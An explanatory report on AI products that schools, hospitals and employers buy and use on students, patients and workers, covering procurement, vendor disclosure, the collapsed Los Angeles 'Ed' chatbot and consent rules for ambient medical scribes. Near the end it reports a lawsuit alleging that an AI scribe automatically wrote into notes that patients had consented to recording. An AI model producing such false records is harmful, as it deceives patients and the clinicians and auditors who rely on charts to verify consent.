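# AI systems that schools, hospitals and employers buy for people who did not choose them

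## The people who buy an AI system and the people it is used on

Many people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) at school, in hospital or at work. A school district, hospital or employer compares products, signs a contract and then uses the system on its students, patients or staff. These people usually have no part in the purchase, and often they cannot decline the system without giving up their schooling, treatment or job.

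A student who searches Google on a laptop that her school district chose for her may see an AI Overview above the usual links. This is a summary that Google's software composes from pages across the web. According to *Google Search*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, these summaries can appear on the Chromebooks that schools hand out, and users can scroll past them but cannot switch them off.

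An ambient scribe records the conversation between physician and patient and drafts the medical note, which the physician then reviews. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers American hospitals that use electronic health records from Epic, the country's largest vendor. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, account for more than 80% of the scribes in those hospitals.

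In the ordinary workplace case, scheduling software assigns shifts, a supervisor issues the roster, and workers read it on their phones. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in place of a human manager or in support of one. Job applicants have even less connection to the software that ranks them, since most never join the firm and may never learn that a program was used.

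Each case involves the same four roles. The vendor is the company that sells or supplies the system, which is sometimes built on another company's model. The institutional buyer is the school system, hospital or employer that selects and pays for the system. The end user operates it. A person subject to the system is anyone it records, scores, teaches or helps make decisions about, whether or not they use it.

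| Role | AI summaries on a school laptop | Ambient scribe | Shift-setting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Google | Abridge, for example | The maker of the scheduling software |
| Institutional buyer | School district | Hospital | Employer |
| End user | Student | Physician | Supervisor who issues the roster |
| Person subject to the system | The same student | Patient, and the physician whose speech it also records | Worker who gets the shifts |

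One person can hold two of these roles. A teacher who must set homework through a learning platform is its end user, and if the platform also reports to the principal how quickly she marks, she is subject to it as well. So is a nurse who has to answer a program's alerts while the program times her answers. Because these people have to use the product, their use is poor evidence that they like it. A vendor that counts log-ins will count the teacher as an active user, although she had no other way to set the homework.

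### Kinds of system

Predictive systems estimate what is likely to happen to a person. Examples from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, include the risk that a patient will return to hospital after discharge or miss an appointment. Monitoring systems gather data on what people do, through cameras, track cards, or software that scans students' activity for signs of danger. Generative systems produce new text or images, such as a medical note, a discharge summary or a practice quiz. A vendor can also add any of these to software the institution already uses, in which case there may be no separate purchase for anyone to question. Education Week (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to students of all ages inside Google Classroom, where previously only adult students could use it. The new tab appeared only in districts that had already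 given students access to Google's AI tools, but schools had little time to work out how to restrict or monitor it.

Some of the software that sets shifts or times workers contains no AI, but researchers generally still count it as algorithmic management. A worker may see no difference between this software and tools that use AI, though the European Union's AI Act covers only the tools that use AI.

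### How common the systems are

American hospitals adopted generative AI quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. They found that 81% used some kind of AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was ambient documentation, at 73%, and 70% used software to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses. Hospitals with any AI used it for about nine of the sixteen purposes on the questionnaire.

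Those figures are shares of hospitals, and the chance that a scribe is used at a given patient's visit is lower. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reports that adoption at Stanford Health Care had reached 48%, when executives had expected 30% by then. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes how one academic health system made a scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025.

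The broadest recent count for American schools is *U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, a survey by the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), whose partners in the work included companies that sell technology to schools. District technology leaders submitted 607 responses between January and March 2026. In the survey, 88% of districts had an AI initiative, most commonly training for teachers, and 41% were introducing AI platforms for teaching and learning. The share of districts using AI in operations, mostly for security, rose from 37% to 64% in a year, partly because the 2026 questionnaire listed more kinds of tool. The share using AI in cameras, which both questionnaires listed, rose from 26% to 41%. Student safety-monitoring tools, listed for the first time in 2026, were used by 38%.

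K-12 Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported from the same survey that 90% of districts have a device for every middle school student, counting districts that let students bring their own, and 88% have one for every high school student. A change a vendor makes, such as a new feature in a search engine, can therefore reach most of a district's teenagers in the week it appears.

The main source on employers is *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The study draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers answered questions about fifteen uses of software, from allocating shifts to tracking location to sanctioning poor work. According to a later OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of firms in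 the United States have at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen uses.

In Europe, 69% of firms had software that instructs workers, 67% had software that monitors them, and only 35% had software that evaluates them. Around 90% of American firms used each kind. About 60% of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one worry, most often that it is unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision (28%).

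The headline figures need some care because the OECD defines adoption broadly, and it attributes the high totals to that definition. A firm that uses software only to schedule shifts counts the same as one that uses it to time every task.

Surveys of workers give smaller numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU states in late 2024 and early 2025. Digital systems monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and set the schedules of 24%. A brief on the same data from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), adds that 21% had their tasks allocated automatically, and that health care is among the sectors where software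 most often directs people's work.

Most of the gap between 79% of firms and 24% of workers probably comes from how the two surveys were designed. A firm counts in the employer survey if it uses any of the fifteen tools on anybody, while workers answered questions about particular tools. Some of the gap may also arise because workers can report only the software they know about.

### Exit and voice

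Someone who dislikes a consumer chatbot can close it and try another, and the company loses a customer. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on how firms and other organisations find out that they are getting worse. The other ordinary remedy he described was voice, in which the unhappy customer or member stays and complains to the management or to anyone who will listen. Exit is simple, but the supplier learns little from it about what went wrong. Complaints provide that information but take more effort, and Hirschman thought they worked better when the person complaining could credibly threaten to leave.

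An institutional buyer, such as a hospital, can let a contract lapse or tell the vendor what must change before it renews. Leaving may be difficult, as American school districts found when Google announced in November 2026 that they could have its search engine with AI or not at all. But a large buyer can still act. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles was using another company's app to block the AI summaries while a member of its school board attacked Google's terms in a public role.

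Patients, students and employees have no contract with the vendor to cancel. They can leave only by changing hospitals, schools or jobs, and even that may not get them away from the system. Ambient documentation is in 73% of American hospitals, so a patient who leaves one hospital to avoid an AI scribe has a good chance of finding one at the next. If the same vendor supplies both hospitals, it loses no revenue when she moves.

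People an AI system is used on have to raise objections through the buyer, which may not pass them on. They have less influence than the buyer, but workers' objections do seem to keep some systems out, at least in countries where employers have to take them into account. In Japan and the four European countries, managers at firms that had adopted no algorithmic management gave staff resistance as the second most common reason, after cost. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills. Schools hear objections too. In CoSN's survey, 64% of districts reported moderate or high concern in their communities about the technology they use for teaching. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) notes that in Los Angeles, members of a local group that campaigns for limits on screen time spoke up during the dispute over Google's summaries.

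Hirschman used schools to show how exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality, and can pay, tend to move their children first, so the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvement. The same could happen if the families who most dislike an AI monitoring program leave for a private school. The district would hear fewer complaints and might assume that the remaining families consent.

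Institutional and consumer AI sometimes overlap, because staff bring their own tools to work. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. 90% said that teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2025, yet 76% of schools had no licence or contract for AI tutoring, and 58% had no written policy on generative AI. European workers seem to behave similarly. The researchers behind the EU survey, writing in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), think that workers drive most use of chatbots on the job, probably on their own devices, whereas employers impose monitoring and automatic schedules.

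A teacher who chooses to use ChatGPT can stop using it, as any consumer can, but her students can't opt out. Principals estimated that 28% of teachers used AI for grading and assessment. A student whose essay goes through a chatbot is subject to that system whether the district bought it or the teacher chose it. Students can also use a school's tool for their own purposes. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, 31% of students said they had talked with AI for personal reasons on a device or program that their school provided.

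### Not asked, not told, not able to refuse

People can lack a choice about a system to different degrees. Perhaps nobody asked them before the purchase, nobody told them the system was running, or they know all about it but cannot refuse.

Not being asked is the mildest of these, and institutions can hardly avoid it altogether, since a hospital cannot poll every future patient before it buys software. Employers can ask more easily because they know who their workers are. Almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD survey consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, though a worker whose union representative was consulted may still feel that nobody asked her. Sometimes the vendor does not ask the buyer either, as when Google added Gemini to Google Classroom without asking schools.

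Not being told does more damage, because a person cannot question or decline something she has never heard of. The OECD asked managers whether they had seen this problem, among others, with such software at their own firms. It can easily happen with hospital risk scores. A program that predicts a patient's chance of deteriorating can run on data already in her record and show the result only to staff, whereas an AI scribe needs a microphone in the room, which she could notice.

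People can be unable to refuse an AI system even when they know how it is being used. The student with the school laptop sees Google's summaries every day and knows exactly what they are, but cannot turn them off. A worker may be able to read the rule the software uses to assign weekend shifts, but have no way to get a roster made differently. In other cases, people have a formal right to refuse, but using it is so burdensome that few people would try. Whether they can use that right in practice depends on the alternative the institution offers.

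A patient can have more control over one AI system than over another in the same hospital. If her physician asks permission before switching on an AI scribe, she knows about the recording and may be able to stop it, even though she had no say in the hospital's purchase. If the hospital also gives her a risk score that nobody mentions, a policy allowing patients to decline such scores would not help her, because she would not know there was a score to decline.

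## How schools, hospitals and employers buy AI

An institution usually buys AI the same way it buys desktop computers or school buses. It specifies what it wants, selects a supplier, signs a contract and later decides whether to renew, a process called procurement. In American public bodies, decades-old laws and habits govern each stage. Their main purposes are to prevent corruption and get good value for taxpayers, and legislators did not design the laws for software that records or scores people.

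*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how these rules work in practice. The researchers interviewed 19 employees, most of them in technology departments, from seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They checked the interviews against the handbooks and contract templates they could get. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves, so they depended on vendors. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and the sample is mostly large cities. School districts may work somewhat differently, but they also spend public money and buy through similar steps.

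### A formal purchase, step by step

A purchase starts when a department decides that it has a problem that software might solve. Vendors often influence this decision, because many city employees learned what AI could do from sales representatives' demonstrations. In a school district, a teacher might raise the problem, but the ordinary process doesn't include students or parents at this stage.

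The buyer then writes a request for proposals, a document that sets out its requirements and the questions vendors must answer. Procurement staff usually write it with the department that wants the product, sometimes with help from lawyers and technology specialists. The questions matter a great deal because vendors tend not to volunteer information. If a school district does not ask how often monitoring software raises false alarms, it will probably not find out before it signs the contract.

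Next, a panel scores the proposals. A procurement specialist showed the researchers one past purchase in which ten city employees had each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The panel then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A school district could put teachers, who would use the product, on such a panel. Students and parents would take part only if the district made a point of inviting them.

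Lawyers for the two sides negotiate the contract, often starting from a standard template. The contract sets the price and how long the deal lasts, and it may also settle who owns the data and who pays if somebody sues over bias. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract covered only five support calls. Some cities require the council to approve every contract, while others let staff sign without a vote. A public vote gives residents a chance to object, but by then staff have already picked the vendor and agreed on a price.

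Vendors generally withhold the working product until an institution signs a contract, so the people subject to the system first encounter it after the institution has promised to pay. Several city employees regretted the terms they had agreed to once a system began to cause harm, but cities often did not renegotiate.

When the contract ends, the buyer decides whether to renew it. The department that uses the product and whoever controls the budget usually have the most influence. By then, students or residents have learned things about the system that nobody knew at the start, but their experience affects the decision only if someone has collected it. Even a dissatisfied buyer may renew because of the cost of switching.

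### Private hospitals and employers

Public bidding rules generally do not bind private institutions, so a private hospital can negotiate with a single vendor and doesn't have to publish the proposals or the contract. In the 2025 hospital survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, non-profit organisations owned 67% of the hospitals, for-profit companies 13% and governments 20%.

When ONC asked hospitals in 2024 who was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, 66% named a special committee or task force and 60% named department heads. IT staff came last among the listed groups, at 41%. ONC listed only staff and their committees, though some of these committees may include a patient.

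Many hospitals get AI from the company that already supplies their electronic health records, which also narrows their choice of vendor. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from that company. Generative AI came from a wider range of suppliers. In 2025, 85% of hospitals that used it had tools from third parties, compared with 61% that had tools from their records vendor. But the records vendor still dominated some tasks. Among hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% relied on the records vendor's tool alone. For these hospitals, buying AI may mean turning on a function in a system they have had for years.

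Private employers have at least as much freedom. An operations or human resources manager can choose the scheduling software, and the finance department can approve the price, without anyone outside the firm seeing either decision. Many firms say they consult their workers, and some countries give works councils a legal say. Elsewhere, the employer decides whether to consult workers and can wait until after it has chosen the product.

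### Routes around the formal process

Johnson and colleagues concluded from interviews that cities acquire most of their AI without a competitive request for proposals. They did not count purchases, but employees in different cities described the same shortcuts.

Cities let employees spend up to a certain amount at their own discretion, typically with a government purchasing card, and only larger purchases have to go out to competition. A procurement director explained that the thresholds sort purchases by risk, with price as the measure. Price is a reasonable measure of risk for office furniture, but an inexpensive chatbot can still expose confidential records or give residents wrong information. In one city, an IT leader said his department often could not see what other departments bought below the threshold. Another city sent everything that involved a vendor through central review, even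 donations.

An organization can start using a free product without any review. An employee can open a ChatGPT account, and a company or university can donate a system or offer a pilot. Palantir, a data analysis company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. In another case, a city employee used a free transcription tool that did not properly ask people for consent to collect their data, and the vendor could have used what the tool recorded to improve its models. A free pilot can also make a product harder to refuse when the vendor starts to charge, for example if a district's teachers have already planned a term's lessons around it.

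A public body can also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has negotiated with the vendor. This saves months of work, and a small district may get a lower price than it could negotiate alone. But the second buyer often accepts the terms as they are, so if the first buyer did not ask about bias or data use, the second does not either.

In the last route, a vendor adds AI to software the institution already uses, as Google did when it added Gemini to Classroom. Six of the 19 city employees described struggling to disable AI features in software their cities needed, and some vendors refused to let cities opt out of new features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a video-call service is easier to replace than the software that runs a city's email and documents.

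These shortcuts also make it hard for an institution to know what AI it has. One employee told the researchers the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues in the same city said it had.

### Why buyers know little about the product

Even in a formal purchase, the buyer usually knows much less than the vendor. Johnson and colleagues list this first among the challenges they think current reforms have not solved. Many employees, especially in smaller cities, did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might give false answers, and the vendor did not mention it. Ordinary software reviews cover security and compatibility, and generally assume that a program does what its makers intended. That assumption is unsafe for AI, which can run without faults and still make poor predictions about the people in a particular city.

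Asking better questions solves only part of the problem, because buyers may not be able to judge the answers. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for statistical measures of performance but did not know what would count as a good result. Vendors often test on their own private data, so a buyer can't compare one company's 90% accuracy with another's.

The cities' second difficulty was a lack of leverage over vendors. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to answer questions, including whether they would train their models on the city's data and how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. Some vendors were open, including one that sold autonomous drones and told a city where its technology performed badly. The city then changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places. But the employees had many more stories about vendors that would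 not cooperate.

The third concerned who was responsible for monitoring a system after the purchase. One city had bought a system that detects gunshots, and the vendor neither reported how well it was working nor explained how to check, so city staff devised their own measures. Some employees liked this control, but seven of the 19 thought that monitoring was the vendor's job. If each side leaves monitoring to the other, a system can run for years without anyone checking it.

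#### What vendors disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, tried to close the information gap with a standard form. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the non-profit CDT.

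Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor said it had used tens of thousands of images but not what they showed. Another ten FactSheets identified the type of data but rarely explained how the vendor had obtained it or which populations it covered.

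Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results. Most of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The vendors that did give numbers often didn't say what data they had tested on, and none reported results on a public dataset. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report, which doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

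The interviews suggest several reasons for the gaps. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. Vendors also worry that competitors will use public records laws to read whatever they tell a government. Some cannot answer because they built their product on another company's model and don't know what went into that model. Not every buyer wants the detail, either, and one city finance specialist said she did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

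These vendors had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, so disclosure by other vendors may well be worse. But a vendor may say more in private than it does in its FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works better as the start of a conversation than as a test. One agency employee described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to catch it out. The researchers recommend that buyers combine the forms with pilots, independent audits or their own tests.

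#### Whether hospitals test for themselves

Hospitals are better placed than most buyers to run such tests because they have records of what happened to past patients. They also have good reason to run them, since a model that predicts deterioration accurately where it was developed may do worse in a hospital whose patients are older or whose staff record symptoms differently.

Paige Nong and colleagues studied how American hospitals use and evaluate predictive models in *Health Affairs* in 2025, using a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. According to a University of Minnesota summary, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models; 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning a model works less well or less fairly for some groups of patients.

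ONC has published figures from the same survey series for 2023 and 2024, covering hospitals that use predictive AI:

| What hospitals tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, for at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, for all or most models | 44% | 57% |

The lower figures from Nong's study probably count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, because *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses that definition for the same kind of question. By this measure, the share of hospitals testing for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year. More than two-fifths of hospitals still could not say that they had checked most of their models, and 21% did not know whether they had evaluated for bias at all.

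The answers come from the hospitals, usually from their head of IT. They don't show how thorough the tests were or whether a bad result led any hospital to drop a model. Larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to test. A patient at a small independent hospital is less likely to be subject to a predictive model, but any model used there is less likely to have been checked on similar patients.

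### What a contract cannot specify

Even a buyer that knew everything about a product on the day it signed could get a worse service than it wanted, because no contract can describe every aspect of quality. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), a paper on when a government should hire a private supplier rather than use its own employees, with prisons as the main example.

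In their model, a supplier can put effort into two things that the contract does not cover. One is cutting costs, which also lowers quality. The other is finding ways to improve the service. Let *e* be the effort spent on cutting costs, *c(e)* the money it saves and *b(e)* the damage it does to quality. If effort is measured in money, the best level for society is where the last dollar of effort brings one dollar of savings after subtracting the damage:

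*c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*

A private supplier with a fixed-price contract keeps all the savings, while the people who use the service bear the damage. It therefore keeps cutting costs until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too much. It also puts too little effort into improvements. If effort *i* produces improvements worth *β(i)*, the best level for society is where *β′(i) = 1*. But the supplier has to negotiate with the government for extra payment, and in the model it gets half the value, so it stops at *½β′(i) = 1*.

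Using public employees has drawbacks in the model too. They need their employer's approval to make savings or improvements, and the government can often go ahead without them once it knows the idea, so they have little reason to look for either. By the same reasoning, the case for private contracts is strongest where improvements matter a lot and where competition or a good contract can limit harmful cuts.

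Schools and hospitals can write some goals for AI products into a contract more easily than others. A school district can require that software be available 99% of the time, or that a certain number of students use it each week, but it can't easily require that students pay attention to the mathematics rather than the animations. If the vendor's payment depends on active users, it gains from features that keep students on the screen, whether or not they learn anything. A hospital's contract for an ambient scribe, which turns conversations with patients into notes, can set a target for the time it saves physicians. It is much harder to write a clause about whether patients still trust their doctor enough to mention their drinking when a microphone is on.

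Hart and his co-authors compared a contractor with public employees who could do the same job. That comparison only partly fits school districts, because most could not build their own chatbot. Their alternative to a flawed contract is often to do without the product or to have teachers and nurses do the work as before.

Defenders of private supply reasonably reply that vendors want the current buyer to renew and other buyers to hear good things about them. One vendor interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues said that in its experience, companies that share more with state and local governments get better opportunities. A vendor that let quality slip to save money could lose far more in future sales than it saved.

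The threat of losing a contract works best when the buyer can see that quality has fallen and is able to leave. With AI in schools and hospitals, students and patients are often the first to notice a problem, but they have no say in whether the contract is renewed. A district may look at the number of log-ins and conclude that the product is working well. Concern for reputation also does little to restrain a company that is about to run out of money, as happened with a chatbot in Los Angeles.

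### The Los Angeles chatbot

In 2023 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, hired AllHere to build an AI assistant for students and their families. The assistant, named Ed, was meant to answer questions about grades and tests in many languages and help students improve. AllHere was a small Boston firm with little or no experience with AI, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026), an investigation for the education news site The 74. The school board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million.

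The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said that AllHere won the contract through legally required bidding and that he had no role in the choice. Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation, dated five months before the board's vote, to a meeting about AllHere at district headquarters. A consultant for the company, who was a friend of Carvalho's, had invited senior district staff and AllHere's chief executive. The reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place. In September 2024, The 74 asked the district for the competing bids and its evaluation of AllHere. A district employee replied 17 months later, asking whether The 74 still wanted the records.

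Carvalho launched Ed in March 2024 and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students at 101 schools. The district later described a much smaller trial, with samples of students and parents at a few schools. AllHere furloughed most of its staff on June 14, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, and its chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district switched Ed off. A former manager at AllHere told The 74 that the company had not properly protected students' private data in the rush to launch. AllHere went into bankruptcy that September.

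The district had paid AllHere about $3 million. It maintained that it had received the services it paid for and achieved its goal of developing a product with individual learning plans. Keierleber and Moore found this hard to verify because hardly anyone seemed to have used Ed. Carvalho promised that a task force would report on what went wrong, which he expected to take about three months, but the task force had published nothing by March 2026.

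In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). They accuse her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. The charges do not concern the quality of the chatbot or the handling of students' data. She pleaded not guilty. The two sides spent much of 2025 discussing how to resolve the case, and as of March 2026 the court file showed no activity since September 2025.

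In a separate investigation, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that the search related to the AllHere contract. The board put him on paid leave, and he resigned on June 21. He has denied wrongdoing, and as of June prosecutors had not charged him with any crime (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure*, 2026). In August, LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) reported that the board had planned to vote on dismissing him for alleged violations of district policy. His lawyers contested the allegations.

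AllHere's collapse shows that the threat of not renewing a contract can be weak. The contract was supposed to last five years, but AllHere failed during the first. After the company abandoned a $1.89 million contract with another large customer, the Miami-Dade school district, the district barred it from new business for three years. But the district did so in November 2024, when AllHere was already bankrupt.

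Checking AllHere's finances and technical record might have helped more. Rachel White, a researcher on school leadership quoted by Peetz Stephens and colleagues, advises districts to have several people vet a vendor, even when someone they trust has recommended it. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, suggests that districts first test a product with a small group of its intended users, then invite public comment. Doing this would have given Los Angeles families a chance to say whether they wanted Ed. After the collapse, a parent told LAist that all they wanted was smaller classes and happy teachers.

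### Attempts to reform procurement

Most reforms try to get buyers to ask for more before they sign. The GovAI Coalition has written a standard contract addendum alongside its FactSheet. A vendor that accepts the addendum agrees to plan for failures, fix them, and let the government monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them.

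In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced a Biden-era memorandum on how federal agencies buy AI with a new one, M-25-22. It directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, for instance by making sure they can move their data, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. California's 2024 guidelines for state agencies require bidders to disclose generative AI in what they offer. Neither document covers purchases by private hospitals or employers.

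The U.S. Department of Education issued guidance in July 2025 on spending federal grants on AI. It lists principles such as keeping educators in charge and protecting students' privacy, but school districts still have to turn these into contract terms and questions for vendors.

In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including many used in education and employment, and a lighter version is for other systems. Under the full version, the supplier takes on duties for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, and the buyer can have the system audited. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses.

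Better clauses don't help when a city gets a product without negotiating a contract, so three of the cities in the American interviews set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. An employee who wants a product fills in a form or contacts the IT department, and specialists assess the risks. Some cities use the assessment to decide how much scrutiny a product needs. A low-risk tool can get approval within a day, while a system that affects people's rights or safety takes longer to review.

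The evidence that any of this changes what institutions buy comes only from individual cases. In one of the cities, where a council policy made AI reviews compulsory, the IT director refused a purchase when the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities could ask the same questions but could not block a sale, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards. This suggests that the authority to refuse matters more than the wording of the questions, though the researchers did not compare purchases before and after a reform. Even a reviewer with a veto has less bargaining power when the AI comes as an update to software the city already depends on.

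## What a real opt-out requires

After an institution has bought an AI system, it can still let individuals decline it. An opt-out is a way for a person subject to a system to avoid it and still receive the schooling, care or job. Institutions use the word loosely, and some of what they call opt-outs would be very hard to use. A real one has to pass five tests:

1. The person knows that the system is in use, early enough to refuse.
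2. Refusing has a technical effect. The microphone stays off, or the software does not calculate the score.
3. The institution offers an alternative of similar quality.
4. Refusing carries no penalty, such as a lower grade, a longer wait or a worse shift.
5. The person can change her mind later.

An opt-out that fails one test can be worthless even if it passes the others. For example, a patient's right to decline a risk score is no use to her if nobody has told her about the score. Some of the tests are also hard to check, since a patient cannot see whether a program has stopped reading her record.

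Notice alone meets only the first test. Patients can learn from a sign that a clinic uses AI, but the sign gives them no way to act on it.

Under opt-in consent, a system stays off until people agree to it, while under an opt-out it runs until they object. This default can greatly affect how many people take part. Yvonne de Man and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of consent to the reuse of health records in research. In the one study that tried both methods, 21% of patients agreed under opt-in, while 96% stayed in under an opt-out. Most of those patients probably had no firm view and accepted the default.

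A right to human review applies after a system has made or shaped a decision. It can help a rejected job applicant, because an employer can reverse a rejection, but it does not help a patient who did not want her visit recorded.

### Permission to record a medical visit

Ambient scribes ought to be an easy case, since a physician can turn off the microphone and write the note herself. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) describes how a clinic might handle it. The clinician explains the tool in plain language and asks everyone in the room for permission at every visit, since a sign in the waiting room is not enough. Following a script, she tells patients that the tool is optional and that declining will not affect their care that day. She notes the answer in the chart and stops recording at once if anyone withdraws.

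A clinic that followed this advice would pass the first four tests, provided that notes written without the scribe were just as good. It would only partly pass the fifth, because stopping a recording does not delete the audio already captured.

The guide is strict because California requires every party to a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Federal law and most states require the consent of only one party. Because the clinician is a party, her consent generally makes the recording lawful in those states, even if the patient objects. New York is one of them, and *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025), from CHCANYS, the state's association of community health centres, found no New York law on ambient tools as of July 2025. A few states have since passed laws specifically on AI scribes.

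| State | Must the clinician tell the patient? | Must the patient agree? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes, and so must anyone else in the conversation |
| Louisiana | Yes, aloud, before recording starts | No |
| Rhode Island | Yes | No |
| New York (July 2025) | No specific rule | No, if the clinician agrees |

Louisiana legislators considered a real opt-out and dropped it. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*, the original bill required the patient's verbal consent, and if the patient declined, the clinician would have had to continue without AI transcription. The final act, in force since August 1, 2026, requires only disclosure and does not mention people who come with the patient.

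Rhode Island's one-sentence law, which took effect in June 2026, requires providers that use AI to document visits to notify patients and check the result for accuracy. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes it in full. Senator Pamela Lauria, who sponsored the law, said in Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients would also be able to opt out, but the text does not give them that right. ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 26-S 2570, An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2026) was more exact, saying that a patient who knows about the AI can ask to opt out. A doctor may well agree to such a request but is not required to by the law.

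Legislators have gone further for therapy. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Colorado and Maine now require a therapist to explain the AI in writing and get consent before using it to record or transcribe a session. Rhode Island has a similar but narrower rule. Patients also tell their family doctors about depression and drinking, but most of these rules would not cover those conversations.

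### When patients find out afterwards

404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits* reports that Mayo, a large American hospital network, records patients' interactions with nurses, including in emergency rooms, unless the patient opts out. Some patients probably do not know they are being recorded. This default is a poor fit for an emergency room, because someone with chest pain is unlikely to read a notice and may not want to start by raising an objection with the nurse. For that patient, the opt-out fails the first test, even if the nurse would gladly turn off the recording.

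Two sets of patients in California have sued over visits where they say they had no choice. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in late November 2025. He said he learned that his July appointment had been recorded only when he read his notes from it, de Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). According to his complaint, the notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, and Abridge, the AI scribe, inserted such statements automatically. Sharp allegedly told him that the audio could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He wants damages, a corrected record and proper consent in future, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient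 AI use*.

If true, the allegation about the notes is the most worrying part of the case. A hospital checking whether its clinicians asked permission would look at the charts, which would show that every patient had agreed.

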